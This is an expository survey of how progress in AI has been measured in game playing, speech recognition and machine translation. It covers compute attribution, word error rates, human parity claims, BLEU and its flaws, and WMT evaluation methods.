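Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation mainly by citing experiments in each field in which more compute improved the results, and the large sums people paid for compute. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement compute accounts for. They also say their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use more compute, so it doesn't measure what faster computers alone would have achieved.

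Experiments that changed only the compute provide a better check. For chess, Grace's range of 30 to 60 points per doubling gives 14 to 28 points a year at the growth rate Thompson and colleagues found. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year, so compute would account for 37 to 74 percent of the improvement, well below 88 percent. In Go, compute grew by 95 percent a year after 1990. At 100 points per doubling, that would add 96 points a year, more than the average of 84 that programs gained since the 1970s. The gain per doubling must often have been smaller, but compute could easily account for more than the half that Grace estimated.

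Thompson and colleagues' measures of compute cause further problems. For chess they used positions examined per second, which depends on software as well as hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. By this measure AlphaZero uses almost 900 times less compute than Stockfish, although it does far more work on each position. For Go they counted the operations per second of the computer that played the games, which leaves out training. The effect of AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training is therefore counted in the unexplained 51 percent, along with the effect of any better methods.

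### Fewer frames in video games

In video games, researchers often measure how much a system has to play before it reaches a given score. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applied the fixed-score method by counting frames of play instead of operations. *Sample efficiency* is one divided by the number of frames needed to reach the score. Dorner used published training curves for 57 Atari games and took each system's median score relative to a human player's.

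The number of frames needed to match DQN, a system from 2015, halved about every 11 months. For three later and mostly stronger systems, the halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months. Progress was uneven, with little improvement in 2016, and the record at the time of Dorner's study was set in 2018.

Over the same period, developers used more frames. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, while the most ambitious project by 2020 used 90 billion, 450 times as many. At 60 frames a second, that is an increase from about 39 days of play to 47.6 years. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, which should be days.) Simulated play had become much faster. DQN's training took nine and a half days, while MuZero, a later DeepMind system, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours on tens of TPUs.

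Dorner also compared the best scores with and without a limit on frames. The record score doubled about every 12 months overall, but every 23 months among systems trained on 200 million frames. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress came from more play and the other half from better algorithms and more compute together. Both trends are based on few data points.

A system can need fewer frames and still use more compute, because it can learn from the same frame many times. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 system, more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating its network more often for each new frame. Dorner cites one version that used 32 times as much compute per frame. If a system needs a tenth of the frames but uses 32 times as much compute on each, its total compute rises 3.2-fold. Most of the improvements Dorner studied added much less compute, but we can't tell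 how much from frame counts alone.

Rainbow's gain also came from new settings rather than a new method. Earlier developers had little reason to use fewer frames, so part of the measured progress may reflect a change in researchers' goals. Learning from less practice matters more for robots, which can't practice thousands of times faster than real time. Dorner found even faster progress on simulated movement tasks but warned against extrapolating it. On one task, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, extrapolating the trend implies that within six and a half years a system would learn from a single frame.

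Compute can also fall while the number of games stays about the same. KataGo played 4.2 million practice games, compared with 4.9 million for the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. But KataGo made most of its moves after 100 to 200 playouts, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero, and it used much smaller networks in its early games.

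## Speech recognition: falling error rates on changing tests

Two game programs can play each other, and the rules decide which one won. To score a speech recognizer, researchers need a person's transcript of the same recording, called the reference. They then count the changes that would turn the program's transcript into the reference. The usual score is the *word error rate*, for which Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, give this formula:

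word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a caller says "please book the early train to Boston on Friday" and the program writes "please look the early train Boston on a Friday". The program has substituted *look* for *book*, deleted *to* and inserted *a*. Three errors in nine spoken words give a word error rate of 33 percent. All three count equally, although only the first is likely to cause trouble. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a program can insert any number of words.

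Cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 percent removes 100 errors from a 1,000-word transcript, and cutting it from 4 to 2 percent removes 20, but both cuts halve the number of errors. If they took equally long, progress slowed to a fifth of its earlier pace when measured in percentage points but stayed constant when measured as a ratio. In a review of progress in AI, the blogger srconstantin first wrote that image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

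Ratios of error rates are more convenient for comparing gains from better methods with gains from more compute, because when error falls as a power law in compute with no floor, each halving of the error rate takes the same multiple of compute.

### From read sentences to telephone calls

Much of the historical record comes from tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes the main tasks. The first had a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar, and later ones used newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations. Each task was harder for computers than the one before, so no single series of error rates covers the whole period. A graph on NIST's web page *Rich Transcription Evaluation* summarizes the results,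 and Grace reprinted a version of it as evidence of progress in transcription.

*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2 to 13.5 percent in one year. In a separate contest that required systems to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the best error rate was 16.1 percent, so the time limit offset roughly a year of progress.

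The best-studied conversations are in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on an assigned topic. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, trace its error rates from 43 percent in 1995 to their own 8.0 percent. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reached 5.1 percent. IBM's Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reached 4.3 percent. The two ways of measuring progress disagree about when it was fastest:

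| Period | Word error rate | Points gained per year | Share of errors removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 0.7 | 6% |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.2 | 4% |

The figures from 2015 on all come from a test that NIST introduced in 2000, with about two hours of Switchboard calls. Those for 1995 and 2004 come from other evaluations, so the early rates are rough.

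The average for 2004 to 2015 combines a plateau, when the error rate stayed around 15 percent, with the sharp drop that followed. According to Grace, the speech researcher Roger Moore thought as late as 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were approaching a limit somewhere between 20 and 50 percent. He was presumably thinking of harder conversations than those in Switchboard, but neural networks were already bringing error rates down again.

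Older recognizers treated each word as a sequence of short sound states. An *acoustic model* estimated how well each slice of the recording fit each state, and a *language model* estimated which sequences of words were likely. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) replaced the statistical formulas in the acoustic model with a seven-layer neural network. With both versions trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the error rate on the Switchboard test fell from 23.6 to 16.1 percent, and errors on voicemail and conference calls fell by more than a quarter. The error rate was five points higher for a one-layer network with the same number of parameters, so the gain did not come from size alone.

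The new system also did about as well as the group's best older one, which was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and adapted itself to each speaker. On three sets of calls, the new system's error rates were 16.1, 18.5 and 27.5 percent, against 17.1, 18.6 and 25.2 percent for the older system. The neural network therefore helped about as much as a roughly sixfold increase in training speech. But Yu and colleagues did not hold compute fixed, and they say affordable graphics chips helped make the training possible.

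### Matching human transcribers

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recognizer had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues put the system's error rate at 5.8 percent and the transcribers' at 5.9 percent. The test has about 21,400 words, so the difference is about 21 words.

To measure the human error rate, Microsoft added the recordings to a transcription company's weekly work without telling the transcribers about the test. One person wrote each transcript and a second corrected it. Researchers had long cited a human rate of 4 percent, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication".

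*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how IBM repeated the measurement with more effort. Three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked their work. Before the check, transcription took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings themselves. The three transcripts had error rates of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent.

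The two companies disagreed much more about CallHome, the other part of the NIST test, which consists of calls between friends and relatives:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On CallHome, Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but about 60 percent more than IBM's best transcriber. Saon, Kurata and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the human error rates to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

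Later in 2017 Microsoft's system reached an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, equal to IBM's figure for human transcribers. Xiong, Wu and colleagues concluded that human accuracy varies with the effort people make. Earlier measurements on another NIST test support this, with error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for very careful transcripts and 9.6 percent for quick ones.

The computers also had an advantage on Switchboard. Saon, Kurata and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They considered human accuracy attainable on Switchboard but still a distant goal on CallHome.

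The reference transcripts contain errors too. Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct them and changed some scoring rules. The old rules often counted a misheard contraction as two errors, for example. When they rescored the same output from IBM's 2021 system, its error rate fell from 4.63 to 2.30 percent. (The published 4.3 percent apparently came from slightly different scoring files.) The best commercial human transcription service they tested scored 4.33 percent under the new rules.

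Such mistakes act like the error floor in the invented example of two transcribers. Correcting them lowered the error rates of six systems by 2.3 to 4.7 points. A reduction of this size makes little difference to a weak system, but it halved the best system's errors. An older IBM commercial service made 2.7 times as many errors as the 2021 system under the original rules and 4.2 times as many under the corrected ones, so the original scoring had understated the progress.

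### The same recordings, better methods

Switchboard researchers commonly train on either about 300 or about 2,000 hours of speech. Comparing systems with the same number of hours removes most of the effect of additional recordings:

| Training speech | Before neural networks | 2012 | By 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | – | 5.0% |
| About 2,000 hours | 17.1% | – | 8.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

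With training data held at about 300 hours, the error rate fell by a factor of almost five. The benefit of adding data depends on the test. In 2021, increasing the training data from 300 hours to 2,000 removed only 14 percent of the remaining errors on Switchboard, but 32 percent on CallHome, where the error rate fell from 10.0 to 6.8 percent.

Even the first row does not hold all data fixed. Tüske and colleagues trained their language models on 24 million words of transcripts, including some from recordings outside the 300 hours. Their combination of three recognizers had an error rate of 6.1 percent without a separate language model and 5.1 percent with the language models.

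The table doesn't separate methods from compute either. The 4.3 percent record comes from four recognizers working together, while the best single one scored 4.5 percent. Even small gains can have several causes. The error rate of IBM's 2015 system fell from 9.3 to 8.8 percent when its developers gave it a larger language model trained on more text and let it consider more candidate transcripts. They attribute 0.1 to 0.2 points of the gain to the extra compute used to consider more candidates.

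### Moore's extrapolation

Around 2000, two studies of broadcast news found that each doubling of the amount of training speech lowered the error rate by the same number of percentage points. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) extrapolated similar results. According to Grace, the extrapolated lines reach zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech.

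Developers have since trained recognizers on that much speech. By 2020, some were training acoustic models on up to 2.2 million hours and still comparing designs to improve accuracy, according to *Transformer in action* (2020). OpenAI trained Whisper, a recognizer it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, according to *Automatic speech recognition*, a history by the transcription company Sonix. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version, Whisper Large v3, still gets 2.0 percent of the words wrong on a set of clearly read English audiobooks.

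This is an inexact test of Moore's forecast. Whisper was trained on audio in many languages and tested on audiobooks rather than broadcast news, and it uses a newer method than those Moore extrapolated from. But the newer method and easier test should have made a zero error rate easier to reach.

The forecast depended on the shape of the curve. An error rate that falls by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in data eventually reaches zero, while one that falls by a fixed percentage never does. IBM's 2021 results were error rates of 5.0 percent with 300 hours of data and 4.3 percent with 2,000. Both patterns fit these results because there are only two of them. The first pattern reaches zero at about 230 million hours, where the second, a power law, still gives an error rate of 1.7 percent.

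The number of hours is also a poor measure of how varied the training audio is. Chen and colleagues trained recognizers of the same size on 11,000 to 180,000 hours from one collection, and for many languages the gains soon leveled off. When they added another 180,000 hours from a different source, error rates for several of these languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, fell sharply again.

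### Scaling curves for speech

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) at Amazon measured scaling curves for an older design, the LSTM, and a newer one, the Transformer. They trained models of various sizes to predict the next moments of sound in voice commands, using up to 23,000 hours of untranscribed recordings.

Prediction error above an estimated floor fell as compute to the power −0.197 for Transformers and −0.167 for LSTMs. Halving it therefore takes about 34 times the compute with a Transformer and 64 times with an LSTM. At small sizes, however, the LSTMs did better. The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement for speech, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text. Where the two curves cross, its compute-equivalent gain is 1. If the curves continue unchanged, the gain at a thousand times that compute is about 3.5:

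1,000^(0.197/0.167 − 1) ≈ 3.5

These curves describe how well models predict sound, and Droppo and Elibol left the relation to transcription for later work. Chen and colleagues measured word errors directly. They trained 13 models, ranging from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. They used the same design and training settings throughout to isolate the effects of scale.

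For each language, the error rate fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters. On six English tests, the average error rate fell from 12.1 to 6.3 percent as the models grew 36-fold, from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 45 times as many parameters. An average over English tests alone leaves out gains in other languages. For the 50 languages with the least training data, the error rate fell from 59 to 45 percent as the models grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters.

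Chen and colleagues also compared models with similar running compute. A small model can use its share to keep several possible transcripts under consideration (a beam search), while a large one can afford to follow only the likeliest. The results on a harder set of audiobooks were:

| Parameters | Transcripts kept in the search | Running compute (trillion operations) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
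| 0.25 billion | 10 | 48.7 | 8.33% |
| 2 billion | 4 | 36.2 | 4.69% |
| 4 billion | 2 | 42.3 | 4.52% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 47.7 | 4.52% |

With more search, the model with 4 billion parameters matched the one with 9 billion, but the smallest model could not make up for its size. Larger models also need more training compute, so in the first three rows developers mostly gain accuracy by using more compute for training.

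There are still few studies of this kind. Chen and colleagues say so, and a later paper, *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025), lists only a handful.

### Accents, languages and long recordings

A recognizer can improve a great deal without lowering its error rate on a familiar test, for example by handling a wider range of circumstances, which Grace thought hard to measure. Circumstances differ even between sets of phone calls, as those in CallHome are more casual than those in Switchboard and sometimes have several people on one end of the line.

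Commercial systems have also done much worse outside the usual tests. VentureBeat's *researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems* describes a study by universities in the United States and Poland and the company Avaya. On a new set of recordings, the error rates were significantly higher than the best published results.

Building a fair test for a wider range of speakers is difficult. As *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript, only what human transcribers write, and they may also find accented speech harder. When speakers read a text aloud, the transcript can be checked against that text.

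Adding languages can make a newer recognizer look worse to anyone who tracks only its English error rate. When NVIDIA extended its Canary 1B model from four languages to 25, the average error rate in English rose from 6.50 to 7.15 percent, but the new version transcribes about three times as fast.

### Accuracy and speed together

The Canary figures come from the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognizers. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of claims of record-breaking results, the leaderboard is meant to address two weaknesses of earlier tests: scores on short English recordings had little room left to improve, and the tests lacked information about speed.

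Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, measure speed by dividing the length of the audio by the time needed to transcribe it. At a speed of 100, an hour of speech takes 36 seconds. They run every open model on the same type of graphics chip. The error rates below are averages over eight sets of short English recordings, including meetings, audiobooks, lectures and business calls, as of March 27, 2026:

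| System | Word error rate | Speed | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 14 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | – | 1 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 418 | 1 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 | 1 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 99 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | 8.14% | 66 | 1,676 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96% | 6,400 | 1 |

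The first four rows list the four most accurate systems, and the others show what developers can gain by accepting more errors. For English, Cohere's system clearly improves on Whisper, making 27 percent fewer errors and running 3.6 times as fast. It is less clearly better than Parakeet, which makes 12 percent more errors but runs 6.5 times as fast. Parakeet's method might match the accuracy of Cohere's system if it used more compute at run time.

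The ranking of systems changes with the type of speech. ElevenLabs Scribe v2, a commercial service, is seventh on short English recordings but first on long ones. Its error rate on the long recordings is 7.32 percent, compared with 9.73 percent for Cohere's system. It also leads on a test of five other European languages, with an error rate of 2.67 percent.

The averages can't extend the Switchboard record because they cover different recordings, so Cohere's 5.42 percent doesn't mean that recognizers have become worse since IBM reached 4.3 percent. Srivastav and colleagues can't fully rule out that some developers trained on the test recordings. The leaderboard gives no speeds for commercial services such as Zoom's and ElevenLabs'.

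### Estimating a rate

None of these speech studies estimates a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, but published results allow a rough estimate of how quickly the need for training data fell. In March 2017, IBM's system, trained on 1,975 hours of speech, had error rates of 5.5 percent on Switchboard and 10.3 percent on CallHome. In May 2021, an IBM system trained on 300 hours did slightly better, with 5.0 and 10.0 percent. The amount of speech needed for a given error rate therefore fell at least 6.6-fold in 50 months, halving about every 18 months or faster.

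But the estimate is based on one pair of systems from one company, and the second may have used more compute for each hour of speech. The estimate also excludes the text used to train the language models. It can't be compared directly with the 16-month halving time for image recognition, which is based on the number of computing operations.

A comparable figure for speech would require training older designs at several sizes on modern data and measuring word errors on a varied set of recordings. Chen and colleagues have published scaling curves for one recent design. AlgoPerf's two speech tasks measure only the gains from training algorithms. The measured rate of progress would also depend on how much compute the comparison uses, because LSTMs gain less from scale than Transformers.

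## Translation: when the score itself is disputed

Two careful transcribers of the same recording should write almost the same words, but two good translators of the same sentence usually won't. One may write that a meeting "was put off" and the other that "they postponed" it. A translation can differ from the reference translation in most of its words and still be correct, so a word error rate would count many good choices as mistakes.

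The score that researchers have used most is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002). It measures how much of a program's output also appears, word for word, in one or more human translations:

BLEU = penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output has *c* words and the reference has a larger number *r*, the penalty is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*). Without the penalty, a program could score well by translating only the few words it was most likely to get right. Researchers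 usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the meeting was put off until next week because of the storm". One program produces "they postponed the meeting until next week because of the storm", which is correct. Another produces "the meeting was put off until next year because of the storm", which is wrong but matches the reference's wording more closely.

| | "they postponed … next week" | "was put off … next year" |
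|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 9 of 11 | 11 of 12 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 7 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 5 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| Matching four-word sequences | 4 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Penalty for length | 0.913 | 1 |
| BLEU | 57.7 | 73.5 |

The wrong translation scores almost 16 points higher. A freer translation, "the storm forced them to postpone the meeting until next week", is also correct but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. If the human translator had happened to write "they postponed the meeting", the first program would have scored 100.

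Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets. It combines the counts from all sentences, so many such accidents average out. But a program that consistently paraphrases more than another will lose points throughout the test, even if its translations are just as good.

### Why BLEU scores don't form a series

A chart of the best BLEU score each year is useful only if the scores are comparable, and even one system's scores can differ widely between languages. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, reported 28.4 for translating English news into German and 41.8 for French. We can't conclude that the French translations were much better, because the languages differ in word order and in how many forms each word has, and each test had its own reference translations.

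The tests also change. Most of the standard ones come from WMT, a yearly conference that runs a translation contest with new texts each time. The organizers deliberately made the 2025 test harder (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They used a program to estimate how difficult each document would be for modern systems and kept the most difficult ones for the news, speech and social media sections. Several translation agencies wrote the reference translations, so their quality may vary between languages. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the next texts would come with instructions on how to translate them, so the 2026 contest also tested how well systems follow instructions.

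Two researchers can get different BLEU scores for the same output on the same test. BLEU compares words, and researchers may disagree about whether a hyphenated compound is one word or two, or whether capital letters matter. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of preparing the text. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that prepares the text in a standard way.

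Many researchers ignored these problems. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Almost 99 percent reported BLEU and about three quarters used no other metric, although researchers had by then proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better. A growing number of papers based their conclusions on differences in BLEU alone, without significance tests or human evaluation. Recent papers also tended to copy older systems' scores from earlier publications without confirming that the data were the same or that the scores were comparable. A trend line through such scores reflects changes in data and text preparation as well as better translation.

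Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how large a difference in score has to be before people notice it. They took many pairs of systems that people had judged and counted how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. When the lead was about one BLEU point, people agreed with the score in roughly two cases out of three. Agreement in four cases out of five required a lead of more than two points, only slightly more than the difference that text preparation alone can make. A larger test set doesn't solve the problem, because it can make a tiny difference statistically significant without making it more noticeable.

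Most newer metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings. Two widely used examples, COMET and MetricX, compare meanings to some extent, so a paraphrase can score well. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues compared metrics with people's judgments of thousands of systems. The system people preferred had the higher BLEU score in about 75 percent of pairs and the higher COMET score in about 83 percent.

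Researchers could build a more consistent series by rescoring old systems' translations with a new metric, since WMT publishes them along with the references and human judgments. But new systems may have trained on the old tests, which have been public for years.

### Sixty-one times less compute

Hernandez and Brown produced the best-known compute figure for translation, using the same fixed-score method as for image recognition. They estimated that a Transformer needed 61 times less training compute to match the score that an earlier system, Seq2Seq, had reached three years before on the 2014 English–French test. This implies that the compute needed halved about every six months, compared with every 16 months for image recognition.

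*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described Seq2Seq, one of the first systems to translate with neural networks alone. Seq2Seq used LSTMs to convert the whole English sentence into a list of numbers and then write the French one word at a time. Its best BLEU score without help from an older system was 34.8, from five networks working together. The best single network scored 30.6. The smaller of the two Transformer models scored 38.1 after training for 12 hours on eight graphics chips.

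The factor of 61 appears to compare that Transformer with all five networks combined. If so, a single Seq2Seq network used only about 12 times as much compute as the Transformer, though its score was also a much lower target. The factor of 61 is too low in one respect, because the Transformer beat the five networks by more than three points and so would have passed their score before its training ended.

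The comparison also doesn't hold data fixed, because Seq2Seq trained on 12 million sentence pairs and the Transformer on 36 million. Vaswani and colleagues estimated their compute by multiplying training time, the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip, which is less reliable than counting the operations in the network.

By their estimates, Google's previous translation system, from 2016, used about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations to reach 39.9 on the same test. The larger Transformer used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹, a sixth as many, and reached 41.8. Switching to the Transformer clearly saved a lot of compute. But this comparison and the previous one both measure the effect of that single invention, and there is little reason to expect a saving of that size every year or two.

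Comparing systems at a fixed BLEU score also assumes that equal scores mean equally good translations, which is doubtful when the systems make different kinds of errors. Seq2Seq could output only 80,000 French words and replaced any other word with an "unknown" marker, whereas the Transformer could assemble rare words from pieces. A missing name may lower BLEU no more than a harmless synonym does, but it matters much more to the reader. If the Transformer's errors were less serious at the same score, its compute saving at equal quality was more than 61-fold. If its choice of words happened to raise its BLEU score without improving the translation, the saving was smaller. This problem doesn't arise in image recognition, where a label is either right or wrong.

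### Human parity in Chinese–English news

In 2018, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English, two years after making a similar claim for speech recognition. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored individual sentences from 0 to 100. The system's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of professional translators and significantly higher than those of non-professional ones.

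Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. The judges saw a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or a whole document, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Some judged adequacy (how well the translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese), and others judged how fluent the English was.

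| Judged on | Shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals judged the adequacy of single sentences, they slightly favored the machine, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Microsoft's result held up under the conditions closest to its own. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human translations by a statistically significant margin. A system that translates each sentence separately may translate the same name in two ways or choose the wrong pronoun, and a judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice these errors. On fluency, the professionals preferred the human version even for single sentences.

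Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and turning it back into English is easier. When they counted only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did when judging the translations, and distinguished more clearly between human and machine work.

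The system and its output stayed the same throughout the dispute, but whether the output matched human translation depended on who judged it, how much of the text they saw and where the text came from. Human ratings are therefore not a fixed scale either, and a date for "human-level translation" is a poor data point for measuring the rate of progress unless the test conditions are reported with it.

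### How WMT's judges score translations now

WMT has acted on some of these criticisms. Its 2025 texts were all originally in the source language, and professional annotators judged the translations in the context of the document. For two language pairs, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error and recording its type and severity, which a formula then converted into a score. For the rest, they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors without sorting them into types and then giving the passage a score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two methods as the de facto gold standards of WMT's evaluations.

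In 2026 the organizers changed the method again. In the new method, which WMT (2026) calls contrastive ESA, an annotator sees three systems' translations of a text together and scores them all. Comparing translations is probably easier than scoring each one alone. *FiRE* (2026), a collection of ranked translations, reports strong agreement among its annotators and attributes it to pairwise ranking being simpler and less ambiguous than absolute scoring. But a translation may get a different score when it appears beside two better ones. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic evaluator, notes that the new method's effect on the results is unknown. Average scores from 2026 therefore can't be compared with those from 2025.

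Scoring methods can disagree about the same translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the systems' ranking depended on the method and on whether the score emphasized accuracy or other qualities. The systems scored higher than the human reference on accuracy.

### The systems in the lead

In 2025 the organizers evaluated 60 systems, including 24 that they had added themselves, mostly general-purpose language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The organizers grouped translations that the test could not reliably separate, and the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. They scored 20 points higher than Gemini on the 100-point scale for English to Icelandic, but were in the third group for English to Russian and the fourth for English to Serbian.

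These results are weak evidence that machines now translate better than people into Russian or Serbian, because the human translations varied in quality. WMT organizer Tom Kocmi told Slator, a translation industry news site, that claims of human parity are unreliable. He noted that the translators worked under time pressure and were not allowed to start from a machine translation.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the 2026 results for 16 language pairs from WMT's published scores. Human translation from scratch came first. The strongest machine entries included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four systems built by participating teams (Lumen, TRIVE, Wayfinder and UvA-MT). The comparison site LLM Reference (*Best LLM for translation*, 2026) lists average ranks across language pairs of 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.8 for Lumen and 8.6 for GPT-5.5. The contest took place in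 the summer, and the site has no WMT scores for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The order below first place depends on how one averages. Annotators scored each spoken recording as a single item, while a software document could contain up to 37 items. Spoken recordings therefore make up 20 percent of the items but 66 percent of the documents:

| Entry | Rank if every item counts equally | Rank if every document counts equally |
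|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Machine translation corrected by a person | 8 | 2 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' own entry | 13 | 20 |

WMT doesn't specify in its published data which average is official. Human translation's first place is also less certain than it looks, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs and annotators scored different systems on partly different texts.

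### How well automatic metrics agree with people

The 2025 contest shows that automatic metrics can be a misleading way to track progress. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human judges rated it considerably worse than the best systems.

One likely reason for such errors is that developers now use metrics to build and run their systems. A program can produce many translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest metric score. Eleven of the 36 teams in 2025 chose among candidates by comparing them with one another (Minimum Bayes Risk decoding), and nine mentioned using metrics that estimate quality without a reference translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that automatic scores may be biased in favor of such systems. Part of the rise in metric scores may therefore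 come from optimizing for the metric without improving the translations for readers.

Kanojia and colleagues collected translations from seven models and used metrics to pick the best one for each of 3,277 documents. About 150 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. They fixed this with a program that identifies languages. They discovered another error only after people scored the translations. MetricX had rated TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, best of the seven, but people gave its chosen translations an average score of 54, compared with 79 for those from GPT-5.5 and 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

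They also checked three metrics that need no reference translation against the human judgments from 2025. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics gave the higher score to the one people preferred in only 56 to 58 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Many such pairs are close in quality, and people disagree about them too. The metrics did somewhat better at ranking whole systems. MetricX's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.29 with the human ranking, which means that about 65 percent of pairs of systems were in the same order. For the other two metrics, the figure was 56 to 59 percent.

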